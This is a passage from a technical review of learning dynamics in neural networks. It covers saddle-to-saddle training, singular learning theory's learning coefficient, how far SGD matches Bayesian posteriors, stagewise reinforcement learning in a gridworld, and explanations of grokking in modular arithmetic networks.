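Γ must also be positive. If y is the product of two independent inputs that are each 1 or −1, neither input alone is correlated with y, so Γ is zero. The requirement therefore excludes parity tasks, in which networks can make progress long before the progress is visible in the loss.

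### How far the proofs reach

Theorems about saddle-to-saddle dynamics in deep nonlinear networks mostly cover only the first step. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which deep ReLU networks leave the origin. It proves that, in the best of these directions, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the 16th layer. The deeper layers are therefore biased towards rank one, as in linear networks. It has been suggested, but not proved, that the network then visits a series of saddles.

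Proofs that cover the whole sequence need simpler networks or special data. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues studied targets that depend on only a few of d inputs. They defined a target's leap as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjectured that training time grows approximately as d², or as d to the power of the leap if the leap exceeds 2. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks and normally distributed inputs, under extra assumptions about how SGD runs, and showed that the network learns the relevant inputs by moving from saddle to saddle.

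Kumar and Haupt say that the settings with formal results are linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data, and that the full sequence in deeper networks is an open problem. Zhang and colleagues found saddle-to-saddle dynamics in simulations of many deep networks. Their theorems on critical points and invariant manifolds apply to these networks, but their analysis of which path training takes does not. Part of their argument is heuristic even for two layers.

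Most of these results concern gradient flow, which takes infinitesimal steps and has no batch noise. Rawal and DeWeese found that their predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and small-batch SGD. This supports using gradient flow to describe the escape from the first saddle, but it doesn't show that noise can be ignored at later saddles.

### Noisy data and the end of training

Training can move through a series of saddles, past the true function, and into overfitting. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) study a network of two tanh neurons learning 2 tanh(x) from noisy data. One neuron would be enough, so the network represents the true function when its neurons are duplicates or one is inactive. They propose a "saddle-saddle-attractor" scenario, in which training lingers near a saddle on a plateau, passes close to the true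 function, and then settles where the network also fits the noise. During the last stage, the training loss continues to fall while the test loss may rise.

Maleknia and Sato prove that, with noisy data, the gradient of the training loss is almost never zero at parameters that give the true function, so gradient descent can't stop there. They also prove that the best fit to the training data is unique, apart from swapping neurons or reversing the signs of a neuron's weights. This result requires bounded weights and at least as many examples as parameters, and it holds with high probability if the noise is small. They claim that a large number of examples also makes it likely. But their bound works only while the total size of the noise stays below a certain distance. That total grows with the number of examples, so the claim holds only if the distance grows too.

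The route past the saddles is a conjecture. A unique best fit doesn't guarantee that every run will reach it. In the work by Martinelli and colleagues, some runs without biases got stuck on lines of duplicated neurons, which is a reason for caution. Weights also grow without limit in the channels, so the assumption that they stay bounded can fail in practice.

### Learning coefficients of linear networks

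Exact learning coefficients exist for linear networks, which makes it possible to compare the dynamical account with singular learning theory. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe published the formula for two-layer linear networks in 2005. For a network with n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, trained on data from a linear map of rank r, it reduces to

λ = (n + r)(3n − r)/8,

plus an extra 1/8 if n + r is odd. The multiplicity m is 2 when n + r is odd and 1 when it is even. For n = 1, the formula gives λ = ½ for both ranks, with m = 2 at rank 0 and m = 1 at rank 1. These are the values for abx when the target slope is zero and when it isn't.

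| Rank of the true map, n = 3 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the first and last rows, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 weights. At rank 0, the two matrices must multiply to zero, and the largest families of solutions have 11 dimensions. The loss rises in the other seven directions, so λ = 7/2. Two of these families cross, which gives m = 2. At rank 3, all nine entries of the product must be correct, so the loss rises in nine directions and λ = 9/2. A regular model with 18 parameters would have λ = 9 in every case.

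A network that learns a map of rank 3 one direction at a time passes near saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2. The values of λ in the table come from different datasets, so they don't show how λ changes along this path. The value 3.5 applies when the data have rank 0, so that returning zero is the best solution. If the data have rank 3, the same parameters form a saddle, where λ isn't defined. Even if the table did describe the path, λ would not change in the last step, from rank 2 to rank 3.

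The two accounts often concern the same parameters. A network with duplicated or inactive neurons computes the same function at many parameter settings, so the saddles that Fukumizu and Amari constructed are also singular points. But λ doesn't determine how long gradient descent takes. In the model abx, λ is ½ at the solutions for both s = 3 and s = 1, yet from the same start the drop comes 2.7 times sooner for s = 3. Flatness affects the timing in deeper networks, where the wait at a saddle without negative curvature follows a power law instead of a logarithm. But this is the flatness of the saddle the network is leaving, whereas λ describes the solutions with the lowest loss.

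## Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian order?

Singular learning theory predicts how the posterior changes as the number of examples n grows, but n may stay fixed during training. Chen and colleagues trained their superposition network on the same 1,000 examples for 225,000 steps, and one run passed through three plateaus. The posterior for those 1,000 examples is a single distribution with most of its mass near the 6-gon, and nothing in it corresponds to the sequence of plateaus.

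Other experiments draw new examples at every step, so one can take n to be the number of examples seen so far. This still matches the Bayesian setting only loosely, because a posterior weights all n examples equally, whereas SGD uses each batch once, to take a small step from its current parameters.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If training moves from phase α to phase β, they expect the posterior odds to switch from favouring α to favouring β at some n. This Bayesian transition is the antecedent of the dynamical one.

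The hypothesis only requires the free energies of the two phases to cross, even if neither phase holds much of the posterior at that point. The move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which SGD made, is an extreme case. Their free energies cross at about n = 1,600, when the 6-gon already dominates. By the free energy formula, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon then each hold about six billionths of the posterior, so the antecedent exists in theory, but sampling the posterior would not reveal it.

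Chen and colleagues list eight different transitions that SGD made in this network and compare the free energy curves for each. The curves cross for six of them. The other two, in which the network goes from one working corner to two, are inconclusive because any crossing would be at a small n, where modest errors in λ or in the constant terms determine whether the curves meet.

For the run with three plateaus, one can check whether the transitions come in the same order in training as in the posterior, though the hypothesis doesn't imply that they do. With the estimated values of λ and the prior's contribution, the first pair of phases crosses at about n = 190. The second pair crosses between n = 230 and n = 380, depending on which value of λ one uses for the 5-gon, so the orders agree, though the two crossings may be close together.

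It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Training lowers the loss, so if the constants are negligible, an antecedent exists exactly when λ rises. A transition that lowers both the loss and λ would then be a counterexample. But the constants may not be negligible. If β has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ lower by 1, but constant terms higher by 8, perhaps because its weights are large, the free energies still cross at about n = 250. Since nobody can calculate all the constants for a realistic network, a defender of the hypothesis could explain away most counterexamples.

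### Transitions that training doesn't make

In the same network, not every Bayesian transition has a dynamical counterpart, since SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

A barrier is enough to cause this. Suppose the loss must rise by at least 0.01 along every path from α to β, and the network moves by gradient descent with added noise of temperature T. The typical waiting time to reach β then grows as exp(0.01/T), apart from slower-changing factors. Sampling the posterior for n examples this way requires T = 1/n, so the exponential factor is about 22,000 for n = 1,000 and about 485 million for n = 2,000. More data therefore raises the posterior odds in favour of β but also makes β harder to reach.

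The noise in SGD can make some moves impossible. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that SGD can't take a deep linear network from a lower-rank solution back to a higher-rank one. Noise of equal strength in every direction has some chance of doing so.

### Gradient descent as a sampler

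The usual argument for connecting SGD with Bayesian learning treats its batch noise as a source of random samples. Gradient descent with constant Gaussian noise follows

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB,

where dB is a random jolt, equally strong in every direction. If it runs for long enough, the probability of finding it at w settles to something proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), the Boltzmann distribution of physics. With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)), ignoring sampling noise. The two are the same if 1/T = n. For other values of T, the result is a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than they should.

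Mandt and colleagues argued in 2017 that SGD approximates Bayesian inference. According to Corlouer and colleagues, the argument assumes that SGD's noise is Gaussian, constant and equal in all directions, and that the loss isn't degenerate. Singular learning theory deals specifically with degenerate losses.

Even if the assumptions held, the argument wouldn't explain transitions during training. For learning rate η, batch size b and gradient noise with variance σ² per example, the temperature is

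T = ησ²/(2b).

Chen and colleagues used η = 0.005 and b = 20. With those values, and σ² = 1 for illustration, T is 0.000125, which corresponds to n = 8,000. T doesn't depend on the number of training steps. At a constant learning rate and noise level, SGD approaches the same distribution throughout training, so any transitions happen before it reaches equilibrium, whereas the free energy formula describes equilibrium itself.

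### Noise that vanishes at the solutions

In the network abx, real batch noise is far from the assumed kind. Suppose the inputs x are normally distributed with variance 1 and the targets are exactly sx. The gradient with respect to a on one example is (ab − s)b x², so its variance is 2(ab − s)²b². This is zero at every solution, where ab = s, and at the saddle, where b = 0.

Corlouer and colleagues derive the general formula for deep linear networks. Without random errors in the targets, SGD noise disappears at every global minimum. They show that the strength of each learned direction then settles exactly at its target value, as in noiseless gradient flow. Their derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced in size and aligned with the target's directions.

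If the targets do contain errors, with variance σ², the learned strength keeps fluctuating around s, with a variance of approximately ησ²s/b in a two-layer network. Each direction taken alone looks like it has a Boltzmann distribution, but the temperature differs between directions. A strength of 3 has three times the variance of a strength of 1, whereas the two variances would be about equal in a posterior with a single temperature.

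SGD also doesn't spread along a set of solutions as a posterior does. In the model abx, small steps leave a² − b² almost unchanged. For s = 2 and positive starting parameters, a run that starts with a² − b² = 3 ends near a = 2, b = 1, while one that starts with a = b ends with both at √2. The posterior covers the whole curve ab = 2, weighted by the prior. Corlouer and colleagues mention earlier work in which SGD got stuck along degenerate directions in this way, and other work in which the weights kept circling critical points without reaching equilibrium.

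These differences didn't change the order of learning in their linear networks. SGD learned the stronger directions first and the loss fell in steps, as with ordinary gradient descent, although SGD usually took longer. In a two-layer network with exact targets, the noise in each direction is greatest when the network has learned half of it. But the continuous equations fit SGD's timing poorly. In one experiment, SGD took 200 units of time to learn every direction, while a simulation of the equations took 30.

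A Bayesian learner would also learn the stronger directions first. If a target has strengths 3 and 1, learning either direction reduces the volume of suitable parameters by a similar amount, but learning the stronger one lowers the loss nine times as much, so the posterior shifts to parameters that capture it at a smaller n. The two orders agree here although neither process causes the other, so a match in order is weak evidence that gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference.

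*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which presents a Bayesian theory of how attention heads that copy their input emerge, gives a similar warning about final solutions. Its theory lets training run forever with some noise and then removes the noise. Ordinary noiseless training removes the noise first, so a run may stay in a poor local minimum and give a different result. The theory agrees with networks trained by Adam, but only because the paper's procedure filters out runs that got stuck.

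### A general solution that gives way

No theorem connects the two processes, so researchers have taken predictions from the free energy formula and tested them on trained networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) does this in a setting where one solution appears and another later replaces it.

They trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input has 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, is the same throughout one input and comes from a fixed list of M tasks. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, and it can do this in two ways.

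The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates t from the earlier pairs as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y contain those pairs and σ² is the noise variance, 0.125. It works for any task, including new ones. The specialised solution relies on knowing the list. It gives each of the M tasks a weight of exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the task's total squared error on the earlier pairs, and predicts with the weighted average. For M = 1 it can ignore the pairs and use the one task it knows.

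The specialised solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks for every finite M, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows. Carroll and colleagues expected the specialised solution's λ to grow with M, since the network has more tasks to store. They put both trends into the free energy formula and got different predictions for small, medium and large M.

| Number of tasks M | Specialised solution compared with the general one | Predicted path | Observed path |
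|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lower loss, lower λ | Straight to the specialised solution | As predicted for M up to 4 |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher λ | General first, then specialised | As predicted for M from 16 to 128 |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher λ | General, with no departure during training | As predicted for M of 362 or more |

With 6 or 8 tasks, the network moved only part of the way towards ridge regression before specialising, and with 182 or 256 tasks it was still between the two solutions when training ended.

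Carroll and colleagues detected the turn by measuring the loss on new tasks, which falls while the network approaches ridge regression and rises when it specialises. As they had predicted, the turn came later for larger M, at step 2,570 for 16 tasks, 3,180 for 32, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. They also plotted how each network's predictions moved along their main directions of variation during training, and the runs with intermediate M bent towards ridge regression. Such plots can show turns even for random walks, so Carroll and colleagues relied on the plots' agreement with the loss on new tasks.

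The LLC comparison could have counted against the formula, whereas the result of the loss comparison was certain in advance because the specialised solution is optimal by construction. If the specialised networks had had a lower LLC than the general ones at M = 64, the formula could have explained a detour only through its constants. But the estimated LLC of the specialised networks rose with M and passed that of the general ones at about the values of M where the detours began.

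The details fit less well. The LLC of the specialised networks stopped rising above M = 32, yet the turn towards the specialised solution came more than four times later at M = 128 than at M = 32. The shrinking loss gap would have to explain that delay. Carroll and colleagues estimated the general solution's LLC from networks trained on many tasks and used that one value at every M, although λ depends on the data. They acknowledge that the solutions that influence a run partway through may differ from those where networks end up. The main results also come from a single random seed.

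The Bayesian account implies that the specialised solution should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite M. But with 362 or more tasks, the networks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered several explanations, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning, but couldn't settle on one. These runs can't contradict the formula, because it doesn't specify how many training steps correspond to a given n.

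The learning rate makes the translation from steps to n even more doubtful. It rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and all the turns came in that period. If n is the number of examples seen, it was growing, and the change from general to specialised is in the predicted direction. If n is 1/T, as in the sampling argument, the rising learning rate means that n was falling. The networks should then have moved towards the solution with lower λ, so the prediction appears to fail, although the formula for T doesn't strictly apply because the networks were trained with Adam.

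### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers, and its own behaviour determines what data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extends the free energy formula to this setting. In place of the loss it uses the regret G(w), the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the network with parameters w. The posterior becomes proportional to

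exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w),

where n is the number of recorded episodes and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them. Most of the episodes come from earlier versions of the network. To correct for this, the estimate multiplies each episode's regret by the probability of its actions under w, divided by their probability under the network that took them.

Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy near a best solution is again nG + λ log n, up to smaller terms. The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than an optimal strategy earns on average from the same starting position. This is true, for example, if each move has only one possible outcome and the network can represent an optimal strategy. For solutions that aren't optimal, the proof also requires a version of Watanabe's variance condition, so comparing phases depends on an extra assumption here too.

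The exponential comes from a convention that treats low cost as high probability, not from the probability of any data, so the scale of n is arbitrary. If every reward were ten times larger, the posterior would change phase at a much smaller n for the same task. The theory can therefore predict the direction of a transition but not how many episodes it will take.

One experiment tested the direction on a network that moves a mouse through an 11 × 11 grid to find cheese. The reward for reaching the cheese at step T is γ^(T−1), so it shrinks with each extra step. In a fraction 1 − α of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest its position is random. Most runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 passed through three phases. In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2 it goes directly to the corner and passes through the cheese if that is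 on the way. In phase 3 it goes straight to the cheese.

The regret dropped sharply between phases and the LLC rose each time. Over 25 runs, with six measurements per phase, the average LLC was 28 in phase 1 (standard deviation 6), 126 in phase 2 (standard deviation 47) and 329 in phase 3 (standard deviation 85).

The rise in the LLC at these drops isn't very surprising, though a fall would have been evidence against the theory. Phase 1 ignores the input, phase 2 uses some of it, and phase 3 uses the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, so almost any reasonable measure of complexity would put them in this order. The result supports the LLC as a measure of complexity in reinforcement learning more than it supports the Bayesian explanation of why the network changes phase.

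The runs with other settings are a stricter test. At γ = 0.99, with α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run skipped phase 2, which the free energy formula allows. Ignoring constants, the posterior passes through phase 2 only if regret falls more per unit of added λ in the first transition than in the second. The average LLC rises by 98 and then by 203, so the first drop in regret must be at least 0.48 times the size of the second. Raising γ makes this less likely because it tends to shrink the first drop relative to the second. Part of the gain from phase 1 to phase 2 comes from speed, and arriving in 10 steps instead of 20 is worth 0.15 at γ = 0.98 but only 0.09 at γ = 0.99. The gain from phase 2 to phase 3 comes largely from finding cheese that the mouse would otherwise miss.

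The skipping therefore goes in the direction the formula suggests. The grid is small enough to calculate every regret exactly, so one could check whether phase 2 disappears at the predicted ratio. If it didn't, that would be clearer evidence against the theory than any result about the direction of the LLC. A match would still need careful interpretation, because a smaller gain in reward also weakens the gradient towards phase 2, which could itself cause the skipping.

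Within phase 3, by contrast, the LLC declined gradually in every run, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy. A shrinking gradient is an unlikely explanation, because a gradient biases this kind of estimate downwards, so the estimate would rise as the gradient disappeared.

The decline is compatible with the free energy formula, under which the solution with the lower λ is preferred if the regrets are equal. But it didn't happen as a jump, and it contradicts the simpler claim that learning always moves towards higher complexity. Lower regret can't explain the decline, so something other than performance appears to favour degeneracy here.

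### Do waiting times follow a chemical law?

Chemists use the Arrhenius law to describe how the rate of a reaction depends on temperature. The rate is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the height of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. If transitions in training are barrier crossings driven by noise, their waiting times should follow a similar law.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a version of this idea. He assumed that the number of steps between two phases is proportional to

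exp(β(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)),

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the free energies before and after the transition and β is an effective inverse temperature. The first test used 500 networks that learned addition modulo 53 from 40 per cent of the possible pairs. Only 168 of them grokked. For those runs he compared the logarithm of the waiting time with the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards with a low R², and he took this as consistent with the hypothesis.

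With a positive β, the formula as printed gives an upward slope. Either the formula or the plotted difference has the wrong sign, or the result goes against the hypothesis. Some of the 332 excluded runs might also have grokked with more training, so the longest waiting times are probably missing, which can distort the slope.

The second test used 60 superposition networks, which can have several transitions per run. Lakkapragada counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. The line now sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a cruder detection method. He judged the experiment inconclusive.

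Neither experiment could have refuted the Arrhenius law, because neither measured a barrier. The free energies of the initial and final states determine the posterior odds, but the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between them. Lowering the free energy of the final state does not lower that barrier. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

One could vary the learning rate to look for barriers without measuring them directly. In the sampling approximation, T is proportional to η, and Corlouer and colleagues confirmed in linear networks that the noise grows in proportion to the learning rate. If E/T is 20, doubling the learning rate lowers it to 10 and shortens the wait by a factor of more than 22,000. If the network is instead leaving a saddle along a direction of negative curvature, doubling the learning rate only halves the number of steps.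 Even rough measurements of when each transition happens would reveal a difference that large.

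## What changes in the landscape during grokking?

In the superposition model, the transitions led to solutions with a lower loss and usually a higher local learning coefficient (LLC). In grokking, the LLC may fall instead. A network first memorises its training examples, and much later switches to a general rule that fits them about equally well but is thought to be simpler.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. It got almost all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other equations until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

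The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the networks had to fill in the multiplication table of a group of permutations. When the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make the delay five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, performance on seen and unseen equations improved at closer to the same time.

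### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. They used weight decay and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with the whole training set at every step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 steps it also got nearly all the others right.

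The trained network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k takes a few whole-number values, the key frequencies.
2. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for all the key frequencies.

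The sum of the cosines is highest for the correct answer, where every cosine is 1. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones, because at frequency 14 an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

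### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues also used these removals to define two progress measures, which they calculated at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the output, and it falls as the adding circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. If it is low, the network can answer those pairs from memory, without the circuit.

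| Period | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit forms well before the test loss drops. Nanda and colleagues attribute the drop to the cleanup, in which weight decay removes the memorised answers that the network no longer needs. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly while the circuit forms and sharply during the cleanup.

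The training loss stays flat during circuit formation, so the network moves from one solution to the other through settings that all fit the training data, without visibly climbing over a barrier. But the measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can only calculate them after training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the drop will come.

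### Why complexity can fall

In the geometric account of grokking, memorising and generalising solutions occupy different regions of parameter space. Both kinds fit the training data about equally well, but the generalising region is more degenerate, so it has a lower λ.

λ can rise or fall in a transition, because only the sum nΔL + Δλ log n has to be negative for free energy to fall. In the move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at n = 1,000, the first term is −20.6 and the second is +10.4, so free energy falls even though λ rises. In grokking, the training losses are nearly equal, so the first term is close to zero. If λ fell by 10, free energy would fall by 69 at n = 1,000.

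This explains why the generalising solution is preferred, but it doesn't produce a Bayesian transition. When the losses are equal and the constants negligible, the free energies of the two solutions never cross, so a Bayesian learner would never favour memorisation. Grokking would then be a dynamical transition with no Bayesian antecedent, contrary to the hypothesis of Chen and colleagues.

A crossing could still exist if the memorising solution gets more complex as the dataset grows. It may be simpler than an adding circuit when it stores ten answers but more complex when it stores thousands. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a similar competition between circuits that differ in how efficiently they use their weights under weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits this account with predicting two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a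 network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops short of perfect accuracy.

The usual theory doesn't describe this kind of crossing, because it treats λ as a property of the population loss, independent of n. A memorising solution has a high population loss and generally isn't a minimum of it, so giving it an LLC requires treating a fixed dataset as the entire source of data.

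### Exact values for quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study such a fixed dataset. Their networks have one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs:

f(x) = V(Wᵀx)².

To add a and b modulo p, the network takes an input with d = 2p entries. The first p one-hot encode a, and the other p encode b. The network has p outputs, one for each possible answer.

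The LLC follows from counting directions. Each hidden neuron has d incoming weights and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by 4 leaves its contribution unchanged, so d + p − 1 directions per neuron affect the function. With K neurons,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

λ stops growing at pd(d + 1)/4, because the network can only represent p quadratic functions with d(d + 1)/2 coefficients each. For p = 5, d = 10 and K = 10, the formula gives λ = 70, well below the cap of 137.5. A regular model with the same 150 parameters has λ = 75, so such a solution is barely degenerate.

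Cullen and colleagues prove the formula for solutions that fit the target exactly, provided that every neuron has nonzero weights and the neurons don't satisfy any special algebraic relations. The architecture must also be "non-defective", which means that the directions from different neurons don't overlap more than simple counting predicts. If only 6 of the 10 neurons are distinct, K becomes 6 and the formula gives 42.

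This lower value can underestimate λ when the spare neurons are copies. Moving two copies in opposite directions can change the function at second order, which raises the loss as the fourth power of the distance. Such directions add to λ, as in the w⁴ example, but the formula omits them. Cullen and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring the solution to be locally smooth.

The formula also requires the loss to rise quadratically whenever the quadratic functions change. Modular addition with p = 5 and K = 10 doesn't meet this condition. It has only 25 possible inputs and 5 outputs, so the loss depends on 125 output values. At a smooth exact solution, the loss can rise quadratically in at most 125 independent directions, so λ is at most 62.5. The formula gives 70 because it also counts changes to the functions on inputs that never occur.

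### Do the formulas rank the solutions correctly?

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second layer fits the data. Each independent hidden feature then adds p directions. They derive the bounds

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

for networks with more than 2p − 1 neurons but far fewer than p². For the generalising solution, they use the general formula with d = 2p, which gives K(3p − 1)/2. The second column of numbers in the table is for the size they used in their main experiment.

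| Solution | p = 5, K = 10 | p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, first layer fixed | 22.5 to 25 | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons distinct | 70 | 80,896 |

The geometric account requires the generalising solution to have the lower value, but here it has the higher one. Even with 6 distinct neurons, the generalising solution has 42 and the memorising one has at most 25. The generalising value falls below pK/2 only if fewer than about a third of the neurons are distinct (at most 3 out of 10, or 343 out of 1,024).

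The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula leaves out every direction in the first layer. Memorising solutions could have a much higher λ if those directions were counted. Cullen and colleagues call the generalising value a generic reference that trained networks may fall below. The formulas therefore don't establish that grokking lowers λ, and the claim depends on the measurements.

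### The measured LLC during training

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training from the training data alone. In their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, they averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The estimate rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. Its curve resembled the curve of the loss on unseen pairs. Other values of p, widths and training settings gave similar results.

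The fall is the best evidence for the geometric account here, because a shrinking gradient could explain part of the earlier rise but not the fall. The rise and fall would also fit the three periods that Nanda and colleagues found if memorised answers and the general circuit coexisted at the peak, though nobody has identified those circuits in these quadratic networks.

It is less clear how closely the LLC tracks generalisation. Cullen and colleagues give no correlation or lead time, and averages over seeds don't show how close together the two events are within one run. A simpler measure, the trace of the Hessian, did about as well during the transition. It peaked and fell along with the LLC until the networks had generalised, after which the trace rose while the LLC kept falling to a plateau.

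The estimates also depend heavily on the sampling settings. For one trained network, changing the tether strength γ and the step size altered the estimate by orders of magnitude. The standard settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so directions with a curvature below about 0.17 contributed less than half their proper share. The walks were also short, at 700 steps of size 0.0001. By the end, a parameter that doesn't affect the loss would have spread to a variance of about 0.07, while the tether eventually allows 0.2. A fall in the estimate could therefore reflect lower curvature at a fixed scale rather than a lower exponent.

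Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC grew linearly with p and with K, as their formula for generalising solutions predicts. But the upper bound for memorising solutions, pK/2, also grows linearly with both, so telling the two formulas apart would require reliable absolute LLC values, which the sampler doesn't provide.

### Large weights and slow weight decay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. They plotted the loss against this norm and typically found an L-shaped curve for training data and a U-shaped curve for test data. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data while doing badly on new data. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches the bottom of the U.

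This suggests a rough timescale. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay alone would halve the weights every 693 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, each halving would take ten times as long. They did find that less weight decay made the delay much longer, and that their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. Liu and colleagues used their explanation to produce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

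Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the run on division modulo 97 used none. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight norm and grokking are often correlated but that the causal relationship remains unclear.

### From lazy to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a stronger counterexample. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They attribute the delay to features that change late. At first the network is in a lazy regime, where its weights move so little that its output is almost a linear function of them:

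f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

Here w₀ is the starting point, and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The network first fits the training data with its initial features and later enters a rich regime, in which it learns new features that suit the task.

Kumar and colleagues name three conditions for grokking. The initial features must suit the task poorly, the network must start in the lazy regime, and the dataset must be large enough for eventual generalisation but not so large that training and test loss fall together. They illustrate the last condition with a network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. With its initial features, the network needs about D²/(2ε) examples, where ε measures how well those features suit the target. If it learns new features, it needs a number proportional to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.25, it needs about 20,000 examples with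 its initial features and possibly hundreds with learned ones, and grokking can occur with dataset sizes between the two.

One can test this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Lowering α also gradually removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why Liu and colleagues found that the weight norm mattered.

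Based on such results, *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a consequence of poor initialisation. Scaling up the target or scaling down the initial weights can put the network in the rich regime from the start and remove the delay.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase that reaches the rich one, and describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the slow phase. The network abx has the same two timescales. Gradient descent soon brings ab close to s, and a weak penalty ½γ(a² + b²) then moves the parameters along the curve of solutions towards a = b. The difference a² − b² shrinks in proportion to exp(−2γt), so halving γ doubles the time this takes. The function abx hardly changes during this drift, but in a larger network, similar drift can change the outputs on unseen inputs.

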